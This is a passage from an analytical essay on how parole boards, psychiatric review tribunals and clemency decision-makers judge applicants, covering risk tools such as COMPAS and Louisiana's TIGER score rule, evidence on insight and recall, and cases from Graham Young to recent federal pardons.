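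New York's board seems to have overridden COMPAS in many of its refusals. A 2021 Vera report that Laqueur and Copus cite examined 168 transcripts of New York hearings that ended in refusal, and most of the applicants had low COMPAS scores. An override makes a prediction more accurate only if the board knows something relevant that the tool leaves out. The people who served their full sentences were arrested for violence somewhat more often than expected from their records, so board members may have had a little information about violence that the program lacked. But the board refused far too many people for that information to justify all the refusals.

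New appointments may have changed New York's decisions more than the tool did. The 2017 rise in releases followed critical press coverage and the governor's appointment of six new commissioners, and by 2018 the release rate was above 40%. Laqueur and Copus can't be sure what caused the rise. They found that choosing whom to release by predicted risk could still have increased releases by almost half in 2018 without raising arrest rates, even under their most cautious assumption.

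### Persuading the assessor instead

When a board relies on an expert's opinion, an applicant's most important conversation may be with the expert. Dyke, Rivas and Schucan Bird, in *Parole decisions about perpetrators of domestic violence in England and Wales*, analysed all 137 such decisions over 18 months and interviewed 20 Parole Board members. Recommendations from professionals, especially psychologists, were by far the strongest predictor of release. The type of offence also mattered, and the size and make-up of the panel may have too.

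Panels and psychologists could have agreed because they saw the same evidence. But if panels were deferring to psychologists, the oral hearing may come too late to help an applicant with a bad report. An applicant who has fooled the psychologist, as Worboys may have done, comes to the hearing with an expert's support. A probation officer who has read the psychologist's report may also repeat its conclusions.

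Moving the judgement to an assessor can still improve it. A psychologist can spend hours with someone, work through a fixed list of risk factors and compare the person's answers with the file, while a panel has to do everything in one hearing. How much this helps depends on the quality of the assessment. In *Risk assessment in parole decisions*, Forde (2014) reviewed 29 papers and concluded that risk assessment in parole was mostly subjective and that practices varied widely. Dyke and his co-authors suggest giving panels more members and telling them what later happened to the people they judged. Psychologists would probably benefit from the same feedback.

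Professional assessments can also contribute to racial differences in a board's decisions. In *Racial Disparities in Lifer Parole Outcomes*, Kathryne Young and Jessica Pearlman examined why parole outcomes differed between black and white applicants in California. Differences in what applicants had done to rehabilitate themselves did not explain the gap. It shrank when the researchers accounted for psychological evaluations, judgements about prison behaviour and prosecutors' recommendations. Together these explained just under half of the gap, according to Walker's *Psychological Evaluations and Other Subjective Assessments Contribute to Racial Disparities*.

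If psychologists tend to see the same answer as more hostile when a black applicant gives it, a commissioner who treats everyone with the same rating alike will refuse more black applicants, even if she has no bias of her own. Young and Pearlman warn that the assessments may create a "veneer of objectivity". Their result doesn't prove that the psychologists were biased, because ratings might differ for reasons connected with real risk. We also can't tell from it how much the formal risk tools contributed, because the same group of assessments included prosecutors' opinions. But it means a board can't show that its decisions are fair just by showing that it followed the experts.

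### Louisiana's score rule

Seven criminal justice experts told ProPublica that Louisiana was the only state to use risk scores to automatically bar large numbers of prisoners from parole. Until 2024, a low score mainly made parole easier to get. Some applicants with a low score who met other conditions, such as completing a course, needed only two of three votes. The Louisiana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 5* (2024) made a low score a condition of parole and required every panel member to agree. Applicants must also have completed certain courses and gone three years without serious misconduct, according to the Louisiana Legislature's *Résumé Digest Act 11 (SB 5)* (2024).

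The rule applies mainly to people who were already in prison. A companion law abolished parole for most offences committed on or after 1 August 2024, according to the Louisiana Legislature's *Résumé Digest Act 6 (HB 9)* (2024). The statute on risk scores still requires an interview before the board paroles anyone, and nothing in it requires the board to cancel hearings. But an interview can't lead to release if the applicant's score is too high. Between August and mid-December 2024, at least 70 people lost their hearings because of their scores.

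The score comes from a tool called TIGER, short for Targeted Interventions to Greater Enhance Re-entry. Researchers at Louisiana State University (LSU) and the corrections department developed it with a federal grant, using 15 years of records on more than 100,000 released prisoners. Keith Nordyke, one of its creators, told ProPublica that they meant it to show which prisoners most needed treatment, counselling and job training.

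In the past, TIGER also helped people win parole. LSU's *Justice Reinvestment* (2021) describes how law students cited low scores when representing applicants before the board. The previous tool had put most prisoners in the middle of its range, and the sociologist Ed Shihadeh, Nordyke's partner, complained that almost nobody got out as a result. TIGER put most of them towards the low-risk end. LSU says TIGER is at least 80% accurate, compared with 62% for the old tool, but doesn't explain how it measured accuracy.

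Most of TIGER's items concern a person's past, including previous crimes, work history, age at first arrest and earlier parole violations. None records what the person has done in prison to change. About 13,000 people, nearly half the state's prisoners, had a moderate or high score when ProPublica reported on the rule, though some were ineligible for parole for other reasons.

One of them, Calvin Alexander, was 70, nearly blind and in a wheelchair, and had served more than half of a 20-year sentence for drug offences. He had taken anger management classes, learned a trade and enrolled in drug treatment, and his disciplinary record was clean. Two months before his hearing, officials wrote to say that his moderate score made him ineligible. Part of the reason was that he had once broken parole on a 1994 drug conviction by drinking and staying out after curfew.

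Alonzo Allen had the same score and a similar record, but he met the board in 2021. His prison warden told members that Allen had worked hard to overcome his addiction and had kept taking classes after doing so could no longer shorten his sentence. One member asked him whether the score might be wrong, and he said it was. The board voted unanimously to release him. Nearly four years later he was working as a lorry driver and had not broken his parole conditions.

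Allen's success doesn't prove that his score was wrong, because a moderate score didn't mean he was certain to reoffend. But the warden's evidence gave the board something to consider besides Allen's word, and under the new rule nobody would have heard that evidence.

### What happened to releases

Louisiana's board paroled 185 people in Governor Jeff Landry's first two years in office, down from 858 in the two years before, according to a later ProPublica analysis. The number of hearings fell from 1,785 to 714, and the share that ended in parole fell from about half to about a quarter. Most of the decline in releases came from holding fewer hearings, since 714 hearings would have led to only about 340 releases even at the old rate.

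The score rule can explain only part of that. It took effect seven months into Landry's term, and the longer required period without misconduct also ruled people out. Francis Abbott, the board's executive director, points out that a 2017 reform had temporarily increased the number of people eligible for parole. As those people left, a larger share of the remaining prisoners had committed violent or sexual crimes, so the board faced harder cases.

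The law's sponsor, Senator Patrick McMath, defended it as a way to stop hopeless applications from delaying deserving ones. That would be a good reason for screening if the board had too many cases, but the number of cases it heard had already fallen by 40% between 2016 and 2023. The board's chair said the changes would make the public safer, and Landry had complained that released prisoners "come back into the system again and again".

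State figures show that 22.2% of people released on parole returned to prison within five years, compared with 40.3% of those who served their full sentences. The board had chosen the parolees partly because they seemed safer, so this gap, which critics of the new law cite, doesn't show that parole itself reduces reoffending. The old board may have been fairly good at choosing, although supervision could have helped too. Either way, the gap weakens the case for taking decisions away from the board.

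A year in a Louisiana state prison costs about $37,000 per person, and a year of parole supervision costs about $2,200. If the drop of 673 in the number of people paroled kept that many people in prison for one more year, the extra cost would be roughly $23 million at those average rates. The Crime and Justice Institute, a research organisation, forecasts that the parole changes will double the prison population by 2034 and require about $2 billion for new prisons, according to Webster, Maldonado and Alcantara (2026) in *Louisiana's Tough-on-Crime Policies Stand to Cost Taxpayers Millions More*. That forecast covers more than the score rule. By early 2026 the population had risen by only about 1,700 from around 28,000, too little to confirm or refute the forecast.

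Prisoners also have less reason to improve. Alexander said that people who couldn't change their scores had lost hope of shortening their sentences. Prisoners in Georgia behaved worse when good conduct could no longer earn them an earlier release. Louisiana's law still rewards some good conduct, because a prisoner with a low score also needs a clean record and completed courses to be eligible. But someone with a moderate score can meet those requirements and remain ineligible.

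Some legal scholars think the rule may break the constitutional ban on increasing a punishment after the crime, but a challenge would be difficult. Reingold and Thomas (2018) argue that changes to parole should count as changes to punishment, but report that lower courts have largely stopped treating them that way. Clarke reports in *Fifth Circuit Holds Louisiana Commutation Changes Not Ex Post Facto* that in 2013 the federal appeals court covering Louisiana upheld state rules that let the pardons board deny hearings to people seeking shorter sentences.

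### Consistency or individual judgement?

A fixed rule treats people with the same score alike, however charming they are. Louisiana's old system did not reliably do so. Some board members refused everyone with a moderate or high score. Tony Marabella, a former judge on the board, gave more weight to conduct and self-improvement and was willing to release people with a moderate score. An applicant's chances could therefore depend on which members heard the case.

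The new law standardises only who is eligible for parole. Prisoners with low scores still face a board whose members disagree. Two of Landry's appointees voted for parole in about 21% of their cases, and the chair voted for it almost twice as often. Because the vote must be unanimous, one strict member can block a release. Tyrone Charles, who had spent 30 years in prison for armed robbery, apologised to his victim at his hearing, and a former prisoner promised him housing and work. Two of the three members voted to release him, but the third voted against it.

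The law also restricts the board's power to release people but not its power to refuse them. Members can't release someone with a moderate score, however strong the other evidence, but they can refuse someone with a low score because they don't believe him. This stops a manipulative applicant from talking his way past a bad score, but an honest applicant with a good score can still be refused because he comes across awkwardly.

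A risk tool would probably do more good if a state used it mainly to identify people who are safe to release. Across many studies, violence tools have been better at identifying people who are safe than people who are dangerous, and New York's results suggest that boards refuse many people whose records show a low risk. A state could release applicants with low scores unless someone gave a specific reason not to, and keep full hearings for the rest. The board would then spend its time on the cases where the score leaves the most doubt. Some low-scoring applicants would still commit serious crimes, and officials would have to defend a policy that had released them with little questioning.

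Louisiana could also have ended most hearings without ignoring how people change. A board can confirm that Alexander uses a wheelchair and has a clean disciplinary record without judging his sincerity. It could review such facts on paper and let applicants correct mistakes in writing before deciding whether to meet them. This would protect the board from being swayed by a persuasive speaker almost as well as a fixed score does. It would still disappoint applicants who want to be heard in person and miss anything that only a conversation would reveal, but people like Alexander would at least have a chance of release.

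## How do psychiatric review boards weigh a patient's own account?

A patient in a secure psychiatric hospital can usually count on regular hearings for as long as the detention lasts, whereas Louisiana can cancel a prisoner's parole hearing because of a score. By the time of a patient's hearing, staff have watched the patient on the ward for months or years. The board will want to know what the doctor in charge thinks, so that doctor is often the person the patient most needs to persuade.

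### Illness and danger instead of punishment

Psychiatric boards are supposed to consider only illness, danger and treatment, whereas a parole board may be able to keep someone in prison because the crime deserves it. In Canada, a person found not criminally responsible because of a mental disorder normally comes under a review board. *Not a "Get Out of Jail Free Card"* explains that these boards don't aim to punish or deter, but that their patients have no fixed sentence, so the restrictions can last indefinitely. American patients often spend longer in hospital than they would have spent in prison. Among 140 patients in one secure New York hospital, the time between the offence and the latest assessment averaged almost 15 years.

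A Canadian board can keep the patient in hospital, grant a conditional discharge, or grant an absolute discharge with no conditions. The board must release anyone who poses no significant threat to the public, as Crocker, Nicholls and colleagues (2014) explain in *Dynamic and Static Factors Associated with Discharge Dispositions*. So in principle, a patient doesn't have to prove that he is safe.

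In England and Wales, a tribunal made up of a judge, a psychiatrist and a specialist lay member hears the case. It receives reports from a social worker and from the responsible clinician, who is in charge of the patient's treatment. Only 9% of hearings in 2013–14 ended in discharge, according to *Predictors of Mental Health Review Tribunal (MHRT) outcome* (Jewell, Dean and colleagues, 2017). But tribunals are the main route to discharge for restricted patients, whom a criminal court has put under special controls because of the risk they pose.

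Because detention depends on illness as well as danger, a patient can gain a great deal by appearing well. Under *Foucha*, an American state can't go on holding an acquitted patient who is no longer ill, even if it still thinks him dangerous. English tribunals have the intermediate option of discharging a patient on conditions. In a recent case described by the Upper Tribunal, which hears appeals, a tribunal provisionally chose this option for a patient known as AN, even though it had found that he had no mental disorder.

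### When disagreeing looks like a symptom

In psychiatry, insight means recognising that one is ill and needs treatment. It matters to a board because someone who thinks he is well may stop taking his medication once he is unsupervised. Insight is one of the HCR-20's five "clinical" items, which cover the person's current state.

A patient who tells the board that he isn't ill may be right. He may have recovered, or a doctor may have misdiagnosed him years ago. But people with psychotic illnesses often don't realise they are ill, so the board may treat his denial as more evidence of the illness. If he agrees with the diagnosis, he may mean it, or he may have learned that agreeing is how people get out. He can also stop mentioning the voices he hears. Ward staff may notice him talking to himself at night or hiding his tablets, but they can't see a belief he keeps to himself.

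"Insight" is difficult to assess partly because it covers several things. A man can accept that he has schizophrenia and still object to a dose that makes him sleep all day. Another may reject the diagnosis but take his monthly injection because it keeps him out of hospital. The second man may well be safer than a patient who describes his illness perfectly and then throws his tablets away. A board that wants to predict behaviour should probably care more about whether a patient takes treatment than whether he accepts the diagnosis.

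Some evidence links poor insight to violence. *Risky Business* (2011), an article on the pressures on clinicians who predict violence, cites a study of 115 people with schizophrenia in a court clinic and a jail. Limited insight was associated with both violence and more severe illness. The result is hard to interpret because severe illness might cause both the violence and the lack of insight.

The invented figures below show how this could happen. In them, 30% of severely ill patients and 10% of the others are violent, whether or not they have insight.

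| | Lack insight | Of these, violent | Have insight | Of these, violent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severely ill | 30 | 9 | 10 | 3 |
| Less ill | 20 | 2 | 40 | 4 |
| Total | 50 | 11 (22%) | 50 | 7 (14%) |

A board that already knew how ill each patient was would learn nothing more about risk by asking about insight, even though insight appears to make patients safer if you look only at the totals.

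Studies that follow patients after a move differ on which HCR-20 items are linked to how patients fare. *Differences Between Readmitted and Non-readmitted Women in an Italian Forensic Unit* describes research by Green and colleagues on 142 patients who left a secure New York hospital, 40 of whom the authorities later sent back. Scores on the historical items were associated with going back, but those on the clinical items were not. In another study of 72 patients who moved from high to medium security, the clinical items and the items about future circumstances contributed most to predicting who would fail.

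The New York result may understate how much the clinical items matter. Assessors there mostly recommend a move for patients with low clinical scores, so the patients who leave have similar scores. That would make a real link between the scores and later trouble hard to detect. Neither study separates insight from the other clinical items. Poor insight is a good reason to ask a patient how he will manage his treatment, but the evidence is too thin to justify keeping him in hospital for poor insight alone.

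### Whose opinion did Ontario's tribunals follow?

Hilton and Simmons (2001) studied tribunal decisions about patients in maximum security in Ontario. The best predictor of a decision was the treatment team's recommendation, particularly the senior clinician's testimony at the hearing. The score from the VRAG, an actuarial tool for predicting violence, was not associated with the tribunals' decisions and did not influence the clinicians' recommendations. Crocker and colleagues point out that clinicians in the province used the VRAG routinely and the result was often on file, so a lack of scores does not explain these findings.

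The tribunals did consider some things that bear on risk. Patients with higher psychopathy scores were less likely to be released, as were those who had assaulted people, broken rules or lied in hospital. VRAG scores didn't matter, even though the VRAG gives psychopathy so much weight. This may be because schizophrenia and a badly injured victim lower a man's VRAG score but are unlikely to reassure a tribunal.

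Physical attractiveness also seems to have counted. This may be bias, or it may reflect patients' health. People who are very unwell often stop washing or looking after their clothes, so a patient who looks good may be less ill.

Later Canadian research on 62 male patients again found that attractive men were more likely to be discharged. But attractive men whose clinical reports mentioned many psychopathic traits were more likely to stay in hospital. Perhaps boards become suspicious of an appealing person when they read warnings about manipulation in his file, as decision-makers in Massachusetts may have done with sexual offenders. The sample was small, so these findings need to be replicated before anyone relies on them.

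The reasons clinicians give may not be the ones that influenced them. McKee, Harris and Rice (2007) found that the factors clinicians considered important were not always the ones related to their decisions. A doctor could sincerely say that a recommendation depended on the patient's insight when it depended on something else in the file. McKee and colleagues also linked decisions to fixed risk factors, so boards may not ignore a patient's past as completely as the VRAG result suggests.

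### Does an English tribunal just agree with the doctor?

Jewell and colleagues followed patients in secure units in south London for two years. During that time 79 of them had a tribunal hearing, and the tribunals discharged 28. The table covers the 75 patients for whom the researchers could find the doctor's recommendation.

| Doctor's recommendation | Discharged | Kept in hospital | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
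| Discharge | 18 | 3 | 21 |
| Continued detention | 9 | 45 | 54 |
| Total | 27 | 48 | 75 |

Tribunals discharged 86% of patients who had their doctor's support and 17% of those who did not, a 30-fold difference in odds. Jewell and colleagues conclude that a patient is very unlikely to succeed without the doctor's support, but nine of the 27 successful patients lacked it. In at least some cases, then, the tribunals did more than approve the doctors' advice.

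As with parole boards and psychologists, tribunals and doctors may agree partly because they see the same evidence. The tribunals discharged 20 of the 37 patients who had shown no aggression in hospital in the year before the study began, but only two of the 19 who had attempted or committed physical violence. Doctors were also much less likely to support violent patients. The patients whom tribunals released had lower HCR-20 scores than the others for current state and future circumstances, but almost the same scores for their past.

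Psychopathy did not predict the result in London. Jewell and colleagues find this surprising because tribunals are meant to consider danger to the public. However, only 16 patients had the trait, so the study could easily have missed an effect.

### What Canadian boards count

Crocker and colleagues examined far more decisions, coding the files from 6,743 hearings for 1,794 patients in Quebec, Ontario and British Columbia who entered the system between 2000 and 2005. The table shows how some facts about a patient changed the odds of conditional discharge rather than continued detention, with the other facts held constant.

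| Fact about the patient or hearing | Change in the odds of conditional discharge |
|---|---|
| In detention at the previous hearing | −89% |
| Violence since the last hearing | −74% |
| Failure to take medication as prescribed | −47% |
| Psychiatric history before the offence | −42% |
| More serious original offence, per point on a severity scale | −25% |
| Alcohol or drug use since the last hearing | No clear change |
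| Clinician used a structured risk tool | +43% |

Most of these facts come from what staff saw, so an applicant can do little about them at the hearing. The boards also considered HCR-20 factors, and release became less likely when the reports mentioned more of the clinical ones. Clinical factors tended to matter more from one hearing to the next, while historical factors mattered less. A patient with a terrible past therefore had a better chance at later hearings if his current state improved.

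The boards were less careful about other evidence. A patient's use of alcohol or drugs made no clear difference to their decisions, although it often leads to failure after release. Previous crimes are among the best predictors of new ones, yet only 35% of the files contained the official criminal record. The seriousness of the original offence counted against patients throughout, even though those with the most serious offences were the least likely to reoffend. New York's parole board seems to have made the same mistake with people convicted of murder.

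Clinicians mentioned a structured assessment tool at only 17% of hearings. Crocker and colleagues suggest that doctors may do a full assessment mainly when they want to support a release, which would explain why discharge was more likely in those cases. Alternatively, boards may be more cautious when they don't receive a proper assessment. If so, some patients are staying in hospital because an assessment is missing, which is hard to reconcile with a law that requires evidence of a threat.

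### Graham Young

Graham Young was 14 when he admitted in 1962 to poisoning his father, his sister and a school friend. The court sent him to Broadmoor, a high-security hospital in Berkshire, and he could not leave within 15 years without the home secretary's consent. At the time, English tribunals could only advise on patients under such restrictions, so release depended heavily on the hospital's doctors. They came to believe he had recovered, and he left in February 1971 after less than nine years.

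Young soon found work at a Hertfordshire company that made photographic equipment. His employers knew that he had received psychiatric treatment but not that he had poisoned people. He put poison in his colleagues' drinks, killing two men and making others seriously ill. A jury convicted him of both murders in 1972.

Young's case is hard for any system that relies on watching patients. He was dangerous because he was fascinated by poison, and an intelligent man can keep that to himself once he knows it worries people. He had reportedly told a nurse at Broadmoor that he would kill one person for every year he spent there. If he did, some of the staff had a warning that should have outweighed any number of pleasant conversations with his doctors.

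The government asked a judge, Sir Carl Aarvold, to review how restricted patients were released. After his report in 1973, the home secretary began to take advice on the most worrying cases from a new board whose members came from outside the treating hospital. Outsiders have no past treatment to justify and may ask why the hospital's staff are so sure, but the board still had to judge patients largely on the hospital's records. A body set up after a scandal is also likely to lean towards refusal. Since 1983, tribunals have been able to discharge restricted patients themselves.

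### Nearly a thousand patients move at once

Events in New York had already shown how many patients might be harmless. Johnnie Baxstrom went to prison for assault in 1959, and doctors there certified him as insane. When his sentence ended, the state kept him in a secure hospital run by the prison department. In *Baxstrom v. Herold* (1966), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that New York had treated him unequally by denying him the jury review available to other people facing commitment to hospital.

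The ruling led New York to move all 967 patients in Baxstrom's position from two maximum-security hospitals to ordinary psychiatric ones, and some later went home. In *From Dangerousness to Risk Assessment of Community Violence* (2000), the sociologist Henry Steadman recalls that two psychiatrists had certified each patient as mentally ill and dangerous. The patients moved whether or not any doctor thought they were ready, so their outcomes largely avoid the bias that arises when doctors choose whom to release.

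Four years later, about half were in ordinary psychiatric hospitals, 27% were living in the community and 14% had died, according to *The Community Adjustment and Criminal Activity of the Baxstrom Patients* (1972). Only 3%, or about 29 people, were in a prison or a hospital for the criminally insane. The researchers followed 121 of those who went home for about two and a half years. Courts convicted nine of them, one for a violent crime.

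Steadman and his colleague Joseph Cocozza reported that about 20% of the patients were violent. *Risky Business* says that courts reconvicted this 20%, but the figure seems to cover patients who assaulted anyone, in hospital or outside, during the four years. On that measure, the psychiatrists were wrong about four patients in five.

In 1974 Steadman and Cocozza reported that patients who were under 50 and had a worse criminal record were more likely to be dangerous. Even in that group, at least two patients were harmless for every one who was dangerous, so they concluded that the most accurate prediction would still be that nobody was dangerous. That is the best prediction if a board cares only about how often it is right. A board that thinks a mistaken release is much worse than a needless detention might still hold the younger men with worse records, but it couldn't justify holding all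 967 patients.

Steadman says people sometimes argued heatedly about these conclusions, and there are good reasons for caution. Many of the patients were well into middle age after years in secure hospitals, and most people become less violent as they get older. Half of the patients were still in hospital four years later, supervised by staff. The result does show that psychiatrists labelled patients dangerous far too readily, but it doesn't show that they can't tell more dangerous patients from less dangerous ones, because they had given everyone in the group the same label.

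Professionals still have incentives to recommend more secure placements than the evidence supports. *Risky Business* cites research in which the possibility of a lawsuit led them to do so, and describes a hospital where staff were still distressed years after a patient they had released killed a relative. Using a formula to assess risk doesn't entirely solve the problem. *Discrimination and Calibration Properties of the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide–Revised* reports that the revised guide overestimated violence among patients in Alberta.

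### Release in stages

Boards can make these judgements easier by deciding whether a patient is ready for the next step, then seeing what happens, rather than whether he will be safe for the next 20 years. *Risk Assessment and Release Decision-Making*, a document on a Connecticut government website, contrasts this with the "all-or-nothing" approach that many American systems once used, including Virginia's until the early 1980s.

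The London patients went through such steps. Doctors might let a patient walk in the hospital grounds, then visit the town with a nurse, then go alone. If a patient has returned on time from 50 trips, that record is better evidence for the tribunal than a promise. The tribunals discharged 16 of the 27 patients who already had unescorted leave in the community, but only two of the 19 who had no leave.

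In the final stage, patients are released conditionally and can be recalled quickly. In England and Wales, the justice secretary can send a restricted patient back to hospital if his mental health worsens and his risk increases, as the Parole Board's *Guidance on Restricted Patients and MHA* (2020) explains. Quebec's board can give a hospital the power to readmit a patient whose risk rises, according to *From Disciplinary Societies to Societies of Control*.

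Oregon built a system around this idea. Its Psychiatric Security Review Board, which began work in 1978, oversees people whom a court has found not responsible for a crime because of insanity. It can keep them under its control for up to the maximum sentence for that crime. The board decides when a patient leaves hospital and sets conditions on housing, medication, drug tests and the like. Community clinics report to the board, and it can order a patient back to hospital even if the patient has not committed a new crime. It therefore regularly learns how its decisions turned out, unlike most parole boards.

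Suppose 100 patients tell a board they will keep taking their medication, and 30 of them will stop. If the board's decision is final, it must identify those 30 from what the patients say at the hearing. If it can instead require a monthly injection at a clinic, it will learn who has stopped when they miss an appointment. The patients' sincerity at the hearing then matters much less, although a patient could still become violent before anyone reacts.

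Few patients reoffend while this kind of supervision lasts. *Role of Mandated Community Treatment for Justice-Involved Individuals With Serious Mental Illness* followed patients for an average of almost five years after they left hospital. Police arrested 8.2% of those on conditional release, compared with 43.8% of those who left without court-ordered supervision. Of the patients who were later found to have regained their sanity and released unconditionally, 25% were arrested.

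The gap of more than 35 percentage points is too large to credit entirely to supervision. Officials choose which patients get conditional release and presumably favour the safer ones. Recall also lowers the arrest rate, because someone who is back in hospital is unlikely to be arrested. But the 25% figure suggests that supervision explains part of the gap, since those patients had also satisfied the authorities that they were well.

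Oregon's figures show a similar contrast. Its board has long cited a reoffending rate below 1% for people under its supervision. In 2018 ProPublica and a local newspaper, the *Malheur Enterprise*, reported that about 35% of the people the board had freed from its control faced new criminal charges within three years. Charges are easier to count than convictions, and the two rates cover different periods, so the true difference is smaller than it looks. Still, a low rate under supervision evidently doesn't mean that patients will stay out of trouble once supervision ends.

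In Canada, 17% of the patients in Crocker and colleagues' project reoffended within three years, and 0.6% committed a serious offence against a person, such as homicide or sexual assault. These rates cover people with conditional and absolute discharges.

The drawback of quick recall is that it sends back many people who have hurt nobody. Crocker and colleagues describe a 2011 study of 76 American women on conditional release, 24 of whom returned to hospital within two years. Eighteen had broken rules, six had committed nonviolent crimes, and none had been violent. Some of those returns may have prevented something worse, but nobody can know how many. Money and housing also affect whether a release lasts. In a British study that Crocker and colleagues cite, patients without close social support were five times as likely to have their release revoked. An honest patient with nowhere good to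 live may therefore be more likely to be sent back than a less honest one with a helpful family.

Recall also works only if supervisors look for the right thing. Graham Young had a probation officer and had to attend a psychiatric clinic, but neither was in a position to notice that he was poisoning his colleagues' tea. Telling his employers about his past might have saved two lives. He would also have lost the job, and many harmless people would lose their jobs if the same rule applied to every patient.

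## What sways clemency decisions, which have no set test?

A president or governor usually makes a single decision on clemency, whereas a psychiatric board can release a patient in stages and recall him if he becomes unwell. The president or governor seldom has to follow a legal test, publish reasons or face an appeal. The applicant may never meet the person who decides, so lawyers, celebrities, religious leaders, paid advocates and journalists often argue the case instead. There is far less evidence about how clemency decisions turn out than about how parole decisions do.

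### Pardons, commutations and reprieves

A pardon forgives a crime but doesn't mean the person was innocent. US federal pardons normally go to people who finished their sentences years ago and want, for example, to qualify for a licensed job. A commutation reduces a punishment without forgiving the crime. It can free a prisoner, sometimes with parole-like conditions, or replace a death sentence with life in prison. A reprieve only postpones a punishment, usually an execution. Many clemency decisions therefore release nobody, so the decision-maker may not need to consider whether the applicant is dangerous.

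Federal applicants send a petition to the Office of the Pardon Attorney. According to *Pardon Attorney* (2018), a chapter of the Department of Justice's manual for prosecutors, the office investigates and asks the prosecutors, and often the sentencing judge, for their views. In pardon cases, the FBI usually checks the applicant's finances, work, family life and reputation. A recommendation then goes through the deputy attorney general to the president, who is free to ignore it.

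The manual treats acceptance of responsibility, remorse and atonement as important in pardon cases. An applicant should be "genuinely desirous of forgiveness rather than vindication", and playing down the crime doesn't help. But officials shouldn't rule someone out just for not expressing remorse. They normally require a five-year wait after conviction or release so they can look at how the person has lived outside prison.

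The traditional grounds for commutation are an unduly severe sentence, old age or serious illness, and help given to the government. Rehabilitation in prison can strengthen the case, as can urgent circumstances the sentencing court didn't foresee.

Some states limit the governor's discretion. In Georgia, the board decides alone. Ohio's governor acts after receiving a recommendation from the parole board, according to the University of Akron's *Expungement/Sealing of Records and Certificate of Qualification for Employment (CQE)*. In Texas in 1998, the governor could delay an execution once, for 30 days, but could commute a death sentence only if the board recommended it. Love's *Reinvigorating the Federal Pardon Process* notes that some states hold public hearings, and that 32 of the 44 states where the governor is responsible for pardons require an annual report on them.

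### Karla Faye Tucker and Stanley Williams

Karla Faye Tucker killed two people with a pickaxe in Houston in 1983. On death row she became a devout Christian and married a prison minister. She admitted the killings and asked the Texas board to let her spend her life in prison. Her supporters included the Pope and the conservative Christian broadcaster Pat Robertson. In one poll, 75% of Texans supported the death penalty but only 45% wanted it for Tucker, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Texas Executes Born-Again Woman After Appeal Fails*.

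In February 1998 the board voted 16–0 against Tucker, with two members abstaining. Its chairman, Victor Rodriguez, said he didn't believe she was being truthful about her conversion, according to the Fort Worth Star-Telegram's *Killer's Last Plea Rejected*. Governor George W. Bush declined to judge her sincerity, saying such judgments were "best left to a higher authority". The day after the vote, he refused to delay the execution, and she died that evening.

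Her sincerity may have made no difference. The Daily Universe's *Texas executes pickax murderer* (1998) reported that the board had turned down all 76 requests from condemned men since 1993. Bush rarely stepped in without evidence of innocence or of an unfair trial, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Texas execution shows Bush's limited role*, and a change of character is evidence of neither. Texas had been more generous between 1925 and 1972, when it commuted the sentences of nearly 20% of clemency applicants.

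Stanley Williams co-founded the Crips, a Los Angeles gang, and a jury convicted him of murdering four people in two robberies in 1979. On death row he wrote books urging young people to stay out of gangs. Hollywood stars asked California's governor, Arnold Schwarzenegger, to spare him, and more than 50,000 people signed petitions, according to HeraldNet's *Schwarzenegger denies clemency to Crips founder* (2005).

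Schwarzenegger refused in December 2005 and explained why in a five-page statement, which the Los Angeles Times' *Governor Didn't Believe Williams Had Reformed* describes. He gave three main reasons for doubting that Williams had reformed or done much good:

- **No apology.** Williams insisted that he was innocent and so had nothing to apologise for. Without an apology and atonement, the governor wrote, "there can be no redemption".
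- **A book dedication.** Williams had dedicated a book to 11 people who had been in custody, including Nelson Mandela. One of them was George Jackson, a prisoner who died in a violent escape attempt. The governor took this as a sign that Williams still approved of violence.
- **Little visible effect.** Gang violence remained common, so the governor questioned whether Williams's message was working.

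The last reason is weak, because nobody could expect one man's books to end gang violence. The dedication is ambiguous, since the people on the list had all been imprisoned and most readers would not think of Mandela as a model of lawlessness. If Williams was innocent, the demand for an apology put him in the innocent prisoner's dilemma. Laurie Levenson, a law professor, thought he had tried to have it both ways by keeping his claim of innocence for the courts while asking the governor to recognise his redemption. A confession might not have saved him, since Tucker had confessed and apologised and the head of the Texas board still didn't believe her.

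Both prisoners would have stayed in prison even with clemency, so neither case depended much on predicting future crime. It was also unclear why personal change should matter. Austin Sarat, who studies law and politics, wrote that the question was whether the governor would show compassion, not whether Williams had earned it. Markel (2005), in *Redemption-Based Clemency for Stanley "Tookie" Williams*, supported sparing him but thought redemption was the wrong reason. Schwarzenegger's critics could fault his reasons, but without an agreed test they couldn't say he had broken a rule.

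### The federal process under Trump

Donald Trump began his second term in January 2025 by granting clemency to about 1,500 people charged over the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021. The table shows how much presidents have differed in their use of clemency. Most of the figures come from the Associated Press's *Trump signs 63 pardons and commutations* (2026), and the figures for Trump exclude the 63 grants he made on 3 December 2026.

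| President | Pardons | Commutations |
|---|---|---|
| George W. Bush | 189 | 11 |
| Barack Obama | 212 | 1,696 in his 2014 initiative |
| Joe Biden | About 80 | 4,165 |
| Donald Trump, both terms | About 364, plus the mass pardon | About 130 |

Reuters reporters Taylor, Prentice and colleagues found that 96% of Trump's second-term clemency grants went to people who did not meet the Justice Department's guidelines, compared with 14% of his first-term grants and under 1% of Biden's (*Forget the DOJ; For a Trump pardon, call 'Bobby' and other influencers*).

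The mass pardon accounts for most of that 96%, since none of its recipients would have qualified. By the reporters' round numbers, about two-thirds of the other 200 or so recipients did not qualify either. Biden's figure is low partly because he commuted so many sentences that he could have ignored the guidelines in about 40 cases and still stayed under 1%. One of his best-known pardons went to his son Hunter, whom he had publicly promised not to pardon.

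The Justice Department says that it still makes consistent and unbiased recommendations and has not departed from its long-standing process. But in a letter to the Senate Judiciary Committee, former pardon attorney Elizabeth Oyer (2026) says that Todd Blanche, who was a nominee for attorney general when she wrote, had fired her the year before because she refused to use her position to do a political favour for a friend of the president. Ed Martin, who later became pardon attorney, left in August 2026, according to ABC News' *Trump says Ed Martin, pardon attorney, is departing DOJ* (2026).

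The White House also has a "pardon czar", Alice Marie Johnson, who spent more than two decades in prison on drug and money-laundering charges. Trump commuted her life sentence in 2018 and pardoned her in 2020 after the celebrity Kim Kardashian lobbied for her. Johnson told reporters that she gives more weight to the views of prison staff than to those of prosecutors who last dealt with the person decades ago, according to The Spokesman-Review. This change makes sense if the aim is to judge what someone is like now, though prison staff can be fooled too.

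### Persuading through other people

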